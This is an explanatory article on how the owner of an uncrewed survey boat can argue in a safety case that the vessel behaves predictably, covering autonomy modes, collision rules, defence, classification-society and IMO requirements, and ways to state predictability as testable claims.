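# Demonstrating that an autonomous vessel behaves predictably without direct operator control

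## Uncrewed vessels and safety cases

An uncrewed surface vessel is a boat or ship that works at sea with nobody on board. Some have a person ashore who steers over a data link, while others carry computers that choose course and speed for hours at a time. Owners use them to map the seabed, inspect offshore structures and, in a handful of projects, move cargo along sheltered coasts. Before such a vessel may work among other traffic, its owner usually has to persuade a regulator that it will behave predictably when nobody is commanding it, meaning roughly that it will stay within limits the owner has stated in advance. The owner does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment.

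The example here is an invented 12 m uncrewed survey boat that runs a sonar along parallel lines a few miles off a busy coast. People in a remote operations centre ashore supervise it or take control. All the boat's figures are illustrative.

### From sensor to rudder

To keep clear of another ship, a person or a computer must sense, understand, decide and act. The survey boat senses its surroundings with radar, cameras, a satellite positioning receiver and a receiver for the radio broadcasts in which ships give their identity, position and course. Software merges the readings into tracks, labels each one as a ship, a buoy or a wave, and projects its motion forward. It uses these projections to calculate the closest point of approach, the smallest distance between two vessels during an encounter. The part that recognises objects in camera images is usually a learned component, whose behaviour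 comes from training on data. A planner compares possible courses and speeds and picks one, and a control system turns the choice into rudder and throttle orders.

The names of the steps vary. DNV GL, a classification society (a body that sets technical rules for ships and inspects them for compliance), calls them detection, analysis, planning and action in a report for the European Maritime Safety Agency. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, divides the process into nearly the same steps in its MASS Code, a non-mandatory code for autonomous cargo ships. The code's text appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026).

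Ships have used radar to sense and autopilots to act for decades, but automating the steps between them is new. Rajabally and Wylie, in *Maritime Autonomy and Safety at Sea*, point out that an autonomous system spans the whole chain, so its safety analysis has to cover much more than that of conventional equipment. An error in one step can also affect the steps after it. Suppose the survey boat's software misjudges a ship's course by 5 degrees. After the ship has travelled 2 nautical miles, it is about 320 m from where the software expected it, and a planner that works correctly from the wrong track can turn a 300 m pass into a collision. Engineers of self-driving cars call this kind of hazard, in which no component has broken down, a functional insufficiency. Rajabally and Wylie note that conventional safety practice, which looks for faults and failures, has tended to neglect it.

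### Remote control, supervised and unsupervised autonomy

A person, a machine or both can perform each step, and this division of work determines the vessel's mode of control. Under remote control, a person commands course and speed over the data link. Under supervised autonomy, the software commands them while a person watches and can intervene. Under unsupervised autonomy, the software commands them and nobody watches, though somebody may be on call. Only remote control counts as direct operator control, because a supervisor does not command the vessel until he or she overrides the software.

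In one borderline arrangement, the software proposes each manoeuvre and waits for a person to confirm it. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, hold that an operator who can veto the proposed action is still in control. That seems right if the boat does nothing until somebody agrees, but it is less clear if the boat goes ahead after ten seconds without a response.

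Whether a supervisor can safely look away is a matter of time. Rødseth and Wennersberg define two quantities: the maximum response time, T_MR, which an operator needs to grasp the situation and take control safely, and the minimum deadline, T_DL, the shortest time ahead for which the automation can reliably predict that it will not need the operator. Nobody has to watch continuously as long as

T_DL > T_MR.

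One paper's opinion is that an operator ashore very likely needs less than a minute. This relies partly on car-driving experiments in which seven seconds seemed to be enough, but a remote operations centre is not much like a car. The paper suggests 20 minutes for a crew asleep on board.

If the survey boat makes 8 knots towards a ship making 12, the gap closes at 20 knots. It shrinks by about 620 m if nobody touches a control for one minute, and by 6.7 nautical miles if nobody does for 20 minutes. A radar only a few metres above the water cannot reliably detect small craft at the longer distance.

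Modes can also change during a voyage. The survey boat's operator might drive it out of harbour by remote control, hand over to the software in the approach channel and keep watching, then look after several boats at once when the survey boat reaches the survey lines. Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, expect most near-term systems to mix modes within a single voyage. The IMO allows this, provided the concept of operations (the document that states the vessel's purpose and where, when and how it will operate) gives the procedure and criteria for each change.

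A vessel's operating mode can change without anyone choosing it. If the data link drops for 40 seconds, a supervised boat is unsupervised for that time. Under the MASS Code, a human master remains responsible in every mode and operators are expected to be able to take over at all times, which they cannot do while the link is down. A safety case therefore has to state the mode in which each claim holds and also cover the transitions between modes.

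### What the autonomy scales measure

Public discussion of autonomous ships relies heavily on numbered scales. The best known is the IMO's four-degree scale, which HFW's *MASS Autonomous ships Developments continue apace* (2021) describes. Degree One is a crewed ship with automated processes and decision support. Degree Two is a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board who can take over. Degree Three is a remotely controlled ship with no seafarers on board. At Degree Four, the ship's operating system makes decisions itself.

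The IMO devised the degrees of autonomy for a review of how its conventions would apply to autonomous ships. Some forms now ask for a ship's degree of autonomy. *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (Crossley, 2026), a note for a marine insurer's members, explains that an ordinary crewed ship should answer "not applicable".

Lloyd's Register, another classification society, published its own autonomy levels in 2016. Marine Link's *LR Defines 'Autonomy Levels' for Ship Design and Operation* (2016) describes the highest, AL 6, as a ship that needs no access during a mission. The society's 2017 code has levels from AL0 to AL6. According to DNV GL's summary, they describe where the operator is, how people and technology share the work, and what opportunity there is to override. Lloyd's Register later recast them as "Accessibility Levels", with AL5 the highest, according to Maritime London.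 The newer name is more accurate because the levels grade who or what can access the ship's systems.

None of this measures predictability. Imagine two boats at the top of either scale. One follows fixed lines at 5 knots and stops whenever its radar shows anything within 500 m. The other threads through traffic using a planner that its makers trained on recorded voyages. They earn the same grade, yet a nearby skipper could forecast the first boat's next move and would have to guess at the second's. (Predictable is not the same as safe, either. A boat that reliably stops dead in front of a tanker is a predictable hazard.)

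A single grade also hides differences between functions on the same vessel. Fire detection may have to run without help for the whole voyage, while navigation does so only in open water. Even one function can change its status, as Rødseth and Wennersberg show with an ordinary autopilot. They call it autonomous when the way ahead is clear for long enough that nobody needs to watch it. Among obstacles they call it automatic, because an operator must keep checking that it is still safe to use. Adding an anti-collision radar that alerts the operator in time makes it autonomous again.

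Some critics argue that numbered levels of autonomy are misleading because a given function, under given conditions, is either autonomous or not. The argument is persuasive, but it leaves the difficult work of verification to be done, since these critics define a function as autonomous when its makers have designed and verified it to run without human help. The levels are still useful for indicating how much depends on the vessel being predictable, because a higher level generally means that fewer people are in a position to correct a mistake.

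### The collision regulations

In any mode, the boat must obey the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), which were written for human watchkeepers. The rules cover three basic encounters between power-driven vessels in sight of one another. When two meet head-on, each turns to starboard so that they pass port side to port side. When two cross and risk colliding, the one that has the other on its starboard side gives way and, if it can, avoids passing ahead, while the other "stands on", keeping its course and speed. A vessel that overtakes, approaching from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam, keeps clear of the one it is passing. The rules otherwise rely on seamanlike judgement. They set no distance at which to turn, but the give-way vessel must act early and substantially, and the stand-on vessel must also act once the other can no longer avoid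 a collision alone. Rule 2 requires whatever precautions "the ordinary practice of seamen" calls for, and it permits a departure from the other rules to avoid immediate danger.

A programmer has to turn "early" and "substantially" into numbers. The encounter rules describe vessels in pairs, so the programmer also has to handle encounters with several vessels at once. For example, a survey boat with a ferry to starboard and a yacht close on its port side needs one manoeuvre that suits both.

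### What the crew used to supply

On a crewed ship this vagueness does not hold up approval, because the officer of the watch resolves it. The officer also handles situations the designers did not foresee, such as a drifting container, a fishing boat that behaves oddly, or a radar that freezes. *Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure* (Twomey, 2025) calls the continuous presence of master and crew a core assumption of the existing regulations. The legal concept of seaworthiness also includes proper manning.

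Much of the evidence that a crewed ship will behave safely comes from the crew's certificates of competency, sea time and examinations under the international convention on seafarers' training. Examinations do not cover every encounter in an officer's career, but a certificate is still useful evidence because people who handle the examined cases well generally cope with similar ones, and because a baffled officer tends to notice, slow down and call the master. Assessors cannot assume that software will generalise in the same way, or that it will detect situations it cannot handle and respond cautiously.

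Established methods for approving machinery are not enough to show that an autonomous vessel behaves predictably without direct operator control. According to Barker and colleagues, these methods either assume a system that does the same thing each time or rely heavily on human operators to reduce the risk. Rajabally and Wylie describe a traditional split in which the supplier shows that a system is safe to operate and the user makes sure that people operate it safely. These responsibilities are hard to separate when the system operates itself.

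Crewed vessels also have accidents. Rajabally and Wylie cite European figures for 2014 to 2021 in which the human element influenced 81.1% of the contributing factors. The figure covers only accidents and incidents that took place, not those that a crew prevented, so it is not the share of accidents that autonomy would remove. Twomey finds limited empirical evidence that autonomy makes shipping safer, beyond the fact that an uncrewed vessel has no crew who could be injured.

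### Claim, argument, evidence

The owner has no officer's certificate to rely on, so has to set out the reasoning in full. Safety cases already serve this purpose in the nuclear, defence and aerospace industries. The smallest safety case has three lines. The claim is the statement to establish, the evidence is the set of facts that support it, and the argument is the reasoning that connects them. The table gives an illustrative example for the survey boat. It includes the matching symbols from Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing such arguments that researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s.

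| Part | Survey boat (illustrative) | GSN symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | At survey speed, the boat stops within 50 m of a stop order. | Goal (rectangle) |
| Argument | Speed, load and a following wind all lengthen a stop, so runs at the permitted maximum of all three cover milder conditions. | Strategy (parallelogram) |
| Evidence | In 30 trial runs at those maxima, the longest stop took 41 m. | Solution (circle) |

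The middle line, the argument, is the easiest to leave out, but it is needed to explain why thirty runs represent stops that nobody has tried. A critic would also look there first. For example, a worn gearbox might engage astern two seconds late, but all the trials used a new one. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater, meaning a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient.

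In GSN, arrows run from the top goal down to whatever supports it, and side boxes hold the context ("survey speed is 8 knots or less") and the assumptions. A strategy cannot rest directly on a solution, so the author has to put smaller goals in between. For the survey boat there would be at least two. The trial report supports the first, that the boat stops within 50 m at the three maxima. It does not cover the second, that no permitted condition produces a longer stop. That goal needs its own evidence, perhaps a calculation or further runs, and the gap would have been easy to miss in a page of prose. However, a diagram cannot show whether the trials were done well or the measurements were good.

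### How safe is "acceptably safe"?

In Britain the usual test is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A risk meets it when the cost of reducing it further, in money, time and trouble, would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction gained. If a second radar cost £60,000 over the survey boat's life and prevented an expected £4,000 of harm, the owner could probably decline it. A lower speed limit in fog that cost a few survey hours a year and prevented the same harm would be hard to refuse. (These figures too are illustrative.)

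The calculation needs an estimate of how likely the harm is, and Rajabally and Wylie doubt that one is always possible for software failures. They describe a risk assessment tool, made for the European Maritime Safety Agency, that avoids the problem by rating how effective the safeguards are instead of how likely the failure is. The tool also calls its lowest band of risk "ALARP", so the term can mean a band on a chart as well as the test just described.

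Shipping regulators commonly ask instead that an autonomous vessel be as safe as a crewed one. Rajabally and Wylie consider this less demanding than ALARP, because a vessel that meets it need not be made safer even if a cheap improvement is available. They also consider it more ambiguous and potentially harder to evidence. Part of the reason is that, as Twomey notes, the IMO's instruments define neither an acceptable level of safety nor a "conventional ship". To show that the survey boat keeps clear of traffic as well as a crewed one, its owner must first find out how well crewed survey boats do so in the same waters.

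## What regulators and class societies require to be shown

Who has to be convinced about an uncrewed vessel depends on its owner, size and work. The survey boat is a commercial vessel under the British flag, so it comes under the Maritime and Coastguard Agency. If it belonged to the Royal Navy, the case would go to the Defence Maritime Regulator, which oversees the Ministry of Defence's shipping. An owner who wants a classification society's certificate must also satisfy that society, and a flag state (the country whose flag a ship flies) may choose to apply the IMO's MASS Code. Two of the three most important texts here explicitly call for predictable behaviour, but none gives a numerical measure of it.

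### Equivalence with a crewed vessel

The most direct demand is in the Ministry of Defence's *DSA03-DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2024), which explains the defence regulations to the "accountable person", the individual who must demonstrate that a vessel complies with them. The ministry considers the rules for autopilots mature, but believes that software that chooses and carries out its own manoeuvres does not fit the existing framework.

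Many rules for crewed ships assume that somebody is on board, so an uncrewed vessel cannot follow them exactly. The ministry therefore applies a principle of equivalence. The applicant must work out what a rule is meant to achieve, then show that the vessel achieves it at least as well as a crewed vessel that complies. For example, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) requires a master who can help people in distress to do so. An uncrewed boat may be unable to take anyone aboard, which the ministry does not count as a breach. It still expects remote controllers who learn of an emergency to tell the authorities and, in some cases, to hold the boat in position as a communications hub for the rescuers.

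Paragraph 5.5 extends the principle to behaviour. To meet the standard, an applicant may have to put more emphasis on evaluation and other evidence that the vessel "will behave in a predictable manner that is safe". The evidence has to cover everything the vessel is intended to do and any reasonably foreseeable emergency. The applicant must also show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, so matching a crewed boat is not enough on its own.

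The ministry does not define "predictable" or list the scenarios that count as reasonably foreseeable. A fishing boat that turns across the survey boat's bow surely counts. A ship that broadcasts a false position might also count, and the owner would have to argue for or against including it.

The amount of evidence required depends on a vessel's autonomy and its distance from the operator. The ministry's chart plots level of control against distance, with shading from green to red as the need for assurance grows. A boat steered by somebody within sight needs the least assurance, while one that makes its own decisions far away, with little or no communication, needs the most. On that logic, a supervised survey boat moves towards the red corner whenever its data link drops, so its owner would be unwise to prepare evidence only for supervised operation.

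The chart shows relative amounts and gives no number of trials or hours at sea. A registration committee also considers the craft's size, speed, novelty, payload and likely contact with other people, and decides whether it is a "vessel" or "equipment". Vessels then receive a risk category of high, medium or low. High- and medium-risk vessels need certificates for their key hazards from the Naval Authority and Technical Group, the ministry's certifying body.

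Whether a system counts as a vessel or as equipment matters for collision avoidance. The regulator's policy is to apply the COLREGs to every autonomous system registered as a vessel, but to consider equipment case by case. Either the boat itself or the wider system around it may comply, so an applicant can rely on a person ashore for part of the task. Whenever nobody ashore is commanding the boat, the applicant has to show that the software can do that part instead.

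### A "potentially unpredictable course of action"

Read literally, the ministry's own definition of "autonomous" is hard to reconcile with paragraph 5.5, which requires the accountable person to show that a vessel behaves predictably. The definition comes from EXTAC 103, a glossary of terms for unmanned naval systems. It describes a system that decides and acts to reach its goals, within defined parameters, using what it has learned and its developing awareness of the situation. The system does this by "following an optimal but potentially unpredictable course of action".

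A vessel that always takes the optimal course can be unpredictable, because a small change in conditions can change which course is optimal. The planner scores each candidate course and takes the one with the lowest score. Suppose a buoy lies dead ahead of a survey boat, and the planner scores a pass to port at 100 and a pass to starboard at 101 (the figures are illustrative). The boat goes to port. On the next run, a gust moves the bow by a degree, the scores swap, and the boat goes to starboard. The software applied the same rule both times without fault, but a person watching from a nearby yacht could not have predicted which way the boat would turn, and even its programmer would have needed the exact sensor readings to do so.

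Paragraph 5.5 and the definition are compatible if "within defined parameters" means that the vessel's behaviour must stay within limits but may vary inside them. For example, the owner may be unable to predict which side of the buoy the boat will pass, but can still predict that it will keep at least 50 m away, stay inside the survey area and not exceed 8 knots. The ministry does not say this explicitly, but it is hard to see how else a vessel that fits the definition could satisfy the paragraph.

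Distance limits work well for a buoy but less well for a ferry, because the ferry's officer has to decide what to do from what the boat seems to be doing. The COLREGs leave the boat almost no freedom when it is the stand-on vessel. When it must give way, a planner that switched between port and starboard every ten seconds might keep the boat at least 300 m from the ferry, but the officer still couldn't tell which way it would turn. The "defined parameters" therefore have to limit how often the boat may reverse a manoeuvre as well as how close it may come.

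### From a broad aim to something a surveyor can check

The classification society Lloyd's Register included the word "predictable" in the requirements of its *LR Code for Unmanned Marine Systems* (2017), seven years before the ministry's current guide. The code covers autonomous and remotely controlled craft on or below the surface, but not operators' training or the risks from mission equipment, such as the survey boat's sonar. The society issued it as a "preliminary release", so it is best read as an early model, and an applicant would have to ask the society which rules it applies now.

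The code has six tiers, which run from a general aim down to particular solutions. For the control system they look like this:

| Tier | Content for the control system |
|---|---|
| 0. Aim | The whole craft is safe, dependable, capable and resilient in all reasonably foreseeable operating conditions. |
| 1. Goal | The control system has enough integrity for people to operate and maintain the craft safely within its limits. |
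| 2. Functional objective (chapter 4, 3.1.2) | The system operates "in a predictable manner", with integrity to match operational and safety needs. |
| 3. Performance requirement (chapter 4, 4.1.6) | The system responds in a "timely, accurate and predictable manner", so far as the equipment and the craft's manoeuvring ability allow. |
| 4. Solution | The applicant supplies this from class rules, recognised standards or a risk analysis. |
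| 5. Justification and guidance | The society left this tier empty in 2017. |

The performance requirements are deliberately qualitative so that different designs can meet them. The applicant therefore has to define "predictable" and persuade the society to accept the definition. The survey boat's owner might propose that, after an order to change heading, the boat settles within 3 degrees of the new heading in 20 seconds (illustrative figures again). A surveyor could check that in an afternoon, but the check would measure how well the boat obeys an order, not how well an onlooker can predict which order the planner will give.

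The wording suggests that Lloyd's Register had the narrower matter in mind. Clause 4.1.6 ties predictability to the limits of the equipment and the craft's ability to manoeuvre, which are properties of machinery. The tier 2 phrase recurs, almost unchanged, in all eight technical chapters except the one on stability, including those on structure, electrical systems and fire. The clauses written specifically for autonomous control do not mention predictability. They require the system to carry out its programmed mission accurately and on time, react to other vessels, accept an override and fail to a safe state.

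The navigation chapter calls for predictable operation from the systems that identify and avoid hazards, so an assessor could ask an applicant to show that the planner's choices are predictable. But none of the chapter's performance requirements repeats the word "predictable", so an applicant could argue that evidence about rudder response alone is enough.

### Evidence in proportion to integrity level

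An applicant submits a verification plan at the start of the project. How thoroughly the society checks each system depends on the system's integrity level, a grade of how dependable it must be. To find the grade, the applicant considers each reasonably foreseeable failure and its consequences for people, nearby objects, the environment and the craft's work. The grade is high if the consequences would be unacceptable, medium if they would be acceptable only because something else mitigates them, and low otherwise. If a system's grades for safety and operations differ, the higher one counts.

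Under a draft table of methods, the society itself appraises the plans of a high-integrity system but accepts the designer's statement of compliance for a low-integrity one. High-integrity systems undergo trials against specified performance criteria, while trials "under normal working conditions" are enough for the other two grades.

The grading saves effort on things that hardly matter, but it can leave functions that affect predictability undertested. Suppose the owner grades the survey boat's camera detector as medium because the radar may detect what the camera misses. The trials then need to cover only normal conditions, and nobody has to measure how many small craft the camera misses in low sun. If rough seas cause both spray on the lens and clutter on the radar, the radar is a weaker backup than the owner assumed.

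Grading also starts from failures, so it may never consider a functional insufficiency, such as a detector that works as designed but misses a kayak. Lloyd's Register covers part of this gap by requiring that neither a software failure nor "unspecified behaviour" escalate into a hazard. Whether a missed kayak counts as unspecified behaviour depends on how carefully the specification was written.

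### Envelope and fallback in the MASS Code

IMO adopted the newest text, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), as resolution MSC.595(111). It covers cargo ships under SOLAS, which the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) summarises as those of 500 gross tonnage or more. It excludes warships, high-speed cargo craft and government ships on non-commercial service. For a ship in scope, the code applies only where the flag state considers compliance with the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. The survey boat is far too small to be covered, but the resolution invites governments to apply the code to smaller vessels "as far as practicable".

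IMO's definition of "autonomous" avoids the ministry's difficulty because it does not mention an unpredictable course of action. It covers processes or equipment "designed and verified" to determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. The code has no general requirement that a ship behave predictably, but two provisions come close. One of the software principles calls for software to perform consistently with its objectives, in a stable and resilient way, in a variety of circumstances. The navigation chapter calls for a ship to follow its planned route within "predefined limits of allowable deviation". The navigation provision is easily the more useful to an assessor, who can check a limit in metres against a recorded track.

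The code says a ship's designers must describe its operational envelope, which sets out the ship's functions, area of operation, weather limits, traffic conditions, connectivity and division of tasks between people and machines. An annex gives an example of a traffic limit, a cap on the number of ships within six nautical miles. Each autonomous system on board also has its own "operational design domain", the range of conditions in which it works as intended, and should be able to detect whether it is still within that range.

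If spray obscures the survey boat's cameras but the radar still works and the boat can carry on safely, perhaps at lower speed, the boat is in what the IMO calls a degraded state, because one system has left its domain while the vessel remains in its envelope. If the radar then fails as well, the boat can no longer stay inside the envelope and must enter a fallback state, such as holding its position. If the engine stops and the boat drifts towards a wind farm, the owner must activate a contingency plan, which might mean calling a tug. The IMO calls a system "unsafe" when, for example, a fault has taken it out of the envelope without bringing it into a fallback state.

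For each fallback state, the applicant specifies in advance, in testable terms, when the ship enters it, what the ship does and how it recovers. The response must avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea, and being in the state must not create an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time. The applicant chooses the states, and their suitability depends on where the ship is operating, since stopping may be sensible on a quiet survey line but dangerous in a shipping lane.

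These requirements make the survey boat predictable only in broad terms. A nearby skipper who knew its documents could say that it will be working within its envelope, in a listed fallback state or under a contingency plan. The navigation chapter covers what it does inside the envelope.

### How the ship should navigate

That chapter requires compliance with the COLREGs and also requires the navigation system to continuously monitor its surroundings, analyse them and project how they will develop. The system's decisions to change course or speed should be "timely", within safe operating limits and based on an assessment of the risk. An action to avoid one collision should not create another situation with an intolerable risk, which applies directly to the survey boat caught between a ferry and a yacht. Like the COLREGs, the chapter does not set a distance or time at which the ship must act.

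Under one requirement, a navigation system that receives a voyage plan should be unable to use or modify it until the master has approved it and somebody has verified that it is correct. Yet when conditions call for a deviation from the plan, the system need only alert the master. The requirement seems to distinguish changing the plan from departing from it temporarily. For the survey boat, swerving round a yacht would be a departure, while reordering the remaining survey lines because a fishing fleet has arrived looks more like a modification. The applicant has to define where a departure becomes a modification, because the boat can wait for approval to modify the plan but must be able to depart from it without approval.

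The human master also needs a simple, immediate override that is independent of the system. Meeting this requirement does not show how the ship behaves before anyone intervenes.

### Risk assessment, tests and approval

The IMO covers a wider range of hazards than the 2017 integrity grading. The applicant must consider random, systematic and systemic hazards, and the IMO's definition of systemic failure includes flaws in a system's structure and unforeseen interactions between its parts. For example, a camera and a planner might each meet their specification but together produce the wrong response to a kayak. The safeguards must allow for single failures and for foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, such as a rough sea that impairs both camera and radar. They should consist mainly of independent layers, with more layers for greater risks.

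The code refers applicants to several methods but makes no single one compulsory. They include IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, and STPA, a technique for finding unsafe control actions as well as broken components. The applicant justifies the form of the results, and the flag state must agree to it.

Approval has five steps, which may overlap: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. In the second step, the applicant writes a verification and validation plan explaining how tests will show that the autonomous functions work. The plan must cover incorrect and unexpected inputs, the order and timing of inputs, the response to faults, and the fallback states. The applicant therefore has to plan for more than "normal working conditions" and commit to the tests before seeing the results.

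The IMO recommends simulation or model tests before full-scale trials, but does not accept simulation as a replacement for those trials. Once the individual systems have passed their tests, the flag state may issue a provisional certificate that limits the ship to a stated area and period during the trials.

The benchmark throughout is the safety expected of a conventional ship, which is the ministry's principle of equivalence applied internationally. The applicant and the flag state agree on the criteria for judging equivalence. This is reasonable when ships differ so much, but two flag states could accept different passing distances for identical ships in the same waters, and a ferry officer could not tell which one applied.

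### When the code may become binding

The code is voluntary for now. It took effect on 1 July 2026, and its provisions are worded with "should". According to the timetable IMO (2026) published when it adopted the code, a working group will consider the framework for an "experience-building phase" in December 2026. During that phase, governments will submit information on how the code works in practice. Work on a mandatory version is due in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032.

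These dates could slip. *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by the classification society DNV (formerly DNV GL), gives 2032 as the earliest date for a mandatory code and reports that the IMO's safety committee recognised it might have to revisit the timetable. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence still expected a mandatory code in 2028. The committee can adopt the mandatory code before the experience-building phase is complete, so the rules could become compulsory before the evidence on how well they work has been collected.

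Small craft will depend mainly on national rules. For the survey boat these are the Merchant Shipping (Small Workboats and Pilot Boats) Regulations 2023, which are based on the third edition of the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's Workboat Code. The Ministry of Defence describes them as the British legislation for operating uncrewed surface vessels. The agency has also published Marine Guidance Note 664, on certifying vessels that use innovative technology.

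The civil and naval routes overlap. The ministry thinks the Workboat Code may be a suitable baseline for its own autonomous craft, and how much of the code applies depends on the operational envelope and an agreed certification strategy. The ministry also allows project teams to use the guidance note when they seek naval certification. An owner who hopes to sell survey boats to both markets should probably write the envelope first, because so much of what both the ministry and the IMO require depends on it.

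| Text | Who judges | Where predictability comes in | What the applicant must show | What the text leaves to the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence guide, 2024 | Defence Maritime Regulator; Naval Authority and Technical Group | By name, in paragraph 5.5 | Safety at least equal to a crewed vessel's, with risks as low as reasonably practicable | The meaning of "predictable"; the list of foreseeable scenarios |
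| Lloyd's Register code, 2017 | The society's surveyors | By name, for most systems on board | That each performance requirement holds, with checks to match the integrity level | The solutions and their numerical limits |
| IMO MASS Code, 2026 (voluntary) | The flag state, or a body it recognises | Indirectly, through the envelope, fallback states and limits on deviation from the route | The safety expected of a conventional ship, with full-scale tests | The envelope, the fallback states and proposed criteria for the flag state to agree |

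## Stating predictability as claims that can be tested

None of these texts gives a test for "predictable", so the applicant has to write one. The word has at least five meanings at sea, and evidence for one may be useless for another. A software engineer might want the program to give the same output every time, while a ferry officer wants to know which way the boat is about to turn.

### Five meanings of "predictable"

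In the narrowest sense, a system is predictable if the same inputs give the same outputs. To test this, engineers can record the survey boat's sensor data during an encounter and feed the recording through the same software several times. A single different course order would refute the claim, and a planner that tries out candidate courses at random could easily produce one. Inputs never repeat exactly at sea, though. The boat that passed a buoy to port on one run and to starboard on the next, because a gust had moved its bow, was repeatable in this sense. It lacked stability, which a joint draft standard on artificial intelligence from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC defines as output that does not change under specified disturbances to the input.

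A system can behave repeatably and still perform badly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, study programs that use language models to carry out tasks such as editing code. They score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 0 when half the runs succeed and 1 when they all succeed or all fail, so a boat that hit a buoy on every run would score 1.

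In a looser sense, a vessel is predictable if its behaviour stays within bounds, even though its exact path varies. If the owner claims that the boat never passes within 500 m of another vessel, one pass at 450 m under the stated conditions refutes the claim. If the claim allows for rare failures, a critic must show more failures than the allowed rate could plausibly produce to refute it.

A boat is predictable to its operator if the operator can foresee what it will do and when it will need help. An assessor could freeze the display in the remote operations centre and ask the operator what manoeuvre the boat will make next. Frequent wrong answers would refute the claim that the boat is predictable. The claim would also fail if the boat forecast that it would need no help for ten minutes, then requested help after four.

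Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" in a similar sense, to mean how well a system's confidence matches its performance. They distinguish calibration from discrimination. A system is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports more confidence before its successes than before its failures. If the survey boat reports 95% confidence before every encounter and handles 95% of them correctly, it is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the operator decide which encounters to watch.

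Other mariners cannot see the operator's display, so they have to predict what the boat will do from its movement, lights and signals. A claim that they can do this needs to be tested with people in their position. Watchkeepers in a ship simulator could say on which side they expect the boat to pass, and the claim fails if they are often wrong. A 5-degree turn may keep the boat 500 m away from a ferry but be too small for anyone on the ferry to notice.

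Turning the COLREGs into numbers can cause the same trouble. *Integrating scenario- and contract-based verification for automated vessels* (Hake, Reiher and colleagues, 2024) defines a head-on encounter for a piece of collision-avoidance software as one in which the vessels are up to 2 nautical miles apart, their courses differ by 170 to 190 degrees, and the other ship lies within 10 degrees of the bow. An engineer can test every part of that definition. But if the courses differ by 168 degrees, the software no longer classifies the encounter as head-on and may stand on, while the officer on the other ship expects both vessels to turn to starboard. The COLREGs tell a mariner who is in doubt to assume that the meeting is head-on, and a definition with sharp boundaries leaves out that rule.

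A vessel can also be predictable in the way it fails. The owner lists the failures that could occur and the state the boat enters after each one. A failure refutes the claim if it leads to a different state or is missing from the list. Dittmann and Blanke (2022), in *Risk mitigation by design of autonomous maritime automation systems*, design for this by having the software isolate abnormal behaviour in one part before it affects the rest. Rabanser and colleagues even prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. This preference has limits, because most owners would rather have an engine that stops without warning once in ten years than one that stops on the first of every month, even though the monthly stop is easy to plan for.

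### Predictable but unsafe, safe but unpredictable

Predictability and safety are separate properties. If a programmer reversed a sign, a survey boat might turn to port whenever it met another vessel head-on. Its operator would soon learn to expect this, but the turn would be dangerous every time because the other vessel would be turning to starboard, into the boat's path. A second boat might never come within a mile of anything, but slow down, turn or circle without anyone being able to tell which it would do next. With so much room it would probably be safe, but its operator could not plan around it.

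Evidence of predictability therefore cannot replace evidence of safety, or vice versa. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of methods, treats the two separately. It assesses predictability by whether the system is correct when it is confident, and safety by how probable a violation is. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score because an average could hide catastrophic harm that occurs 1% of the time if the system behaves well the other 99%.

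Predictability and performance help each other. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. The performance of one depends so closely on how winding the road is that a simple formula can forecast it. Two others show no simple pattern with either bends or fog. The paper argues that the more predictable system is preferable, other things being equal. An owner can keep the first car off winding roads and get a much better record from it, but has no similar way to improve the other two. A vessel's operational envelope can likewise be restricted to conditions in which it performs well.

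### The general form of a claim

A testable claim about the boat has four parts: if assumptions A hold, then guarantee G holds, with a probability of failure of at most p per encounter, at a stated level of confidence. In symbols,

P(G fails | A holds) ≤ p.

The pairing of A and G comes from contract-based design, in which engineers write down what each component needs from its surroundings and what it promises in return. Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues (2024), in *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification*, apply it to a passenger ferry that avoids collisions by changing speed along a fixed path. The ferry guarantees a safe minimum distance to obstacles. Its motion planner can deliver this only on four assumptions:

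- Somebody has entered a valid route and safe distance.
- The planner receives data on every relevant obstacle.
- It receives data on the ferry's own position and movement.
- The positioning system moves the ferry as ordered.

The last three have to hold to an agreed accuracy. One component often assumes something that another has to guarantee, as when the planner relies on obstacle data from the perception system. *Towards contract-based verification for autonomous vessels* (2023) expresses such contracts in the notation of an automated theorem prover, so that a computer can check whether they are compatible.

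For the survey boat, the assumptions A cover traffic, weather and the health of its sensors. Without A, nobody can test the claim. "The boat keeps 500 m from other vessels" is false as soon as somebody on a jet ski chases it. If the owner can then exclude jet skis, and later fog, no result can refute the claim. Without A, the tester also cannot know which conditions to try.

The failure rate has no fixed value without A either. Suppose the boat fails in 1 in 1,000 encounters in clear weather and 1 in 20 in fog (illustrative figures). Its overall failure rate is about 1 in 500 if 2% of encounters take place in fog, and about 1 in 90 if 20% do. Even with A in place, the rate depends on the mix of easy and hard encounters that A permits, so the tests need a mix like the one the boat will meet.

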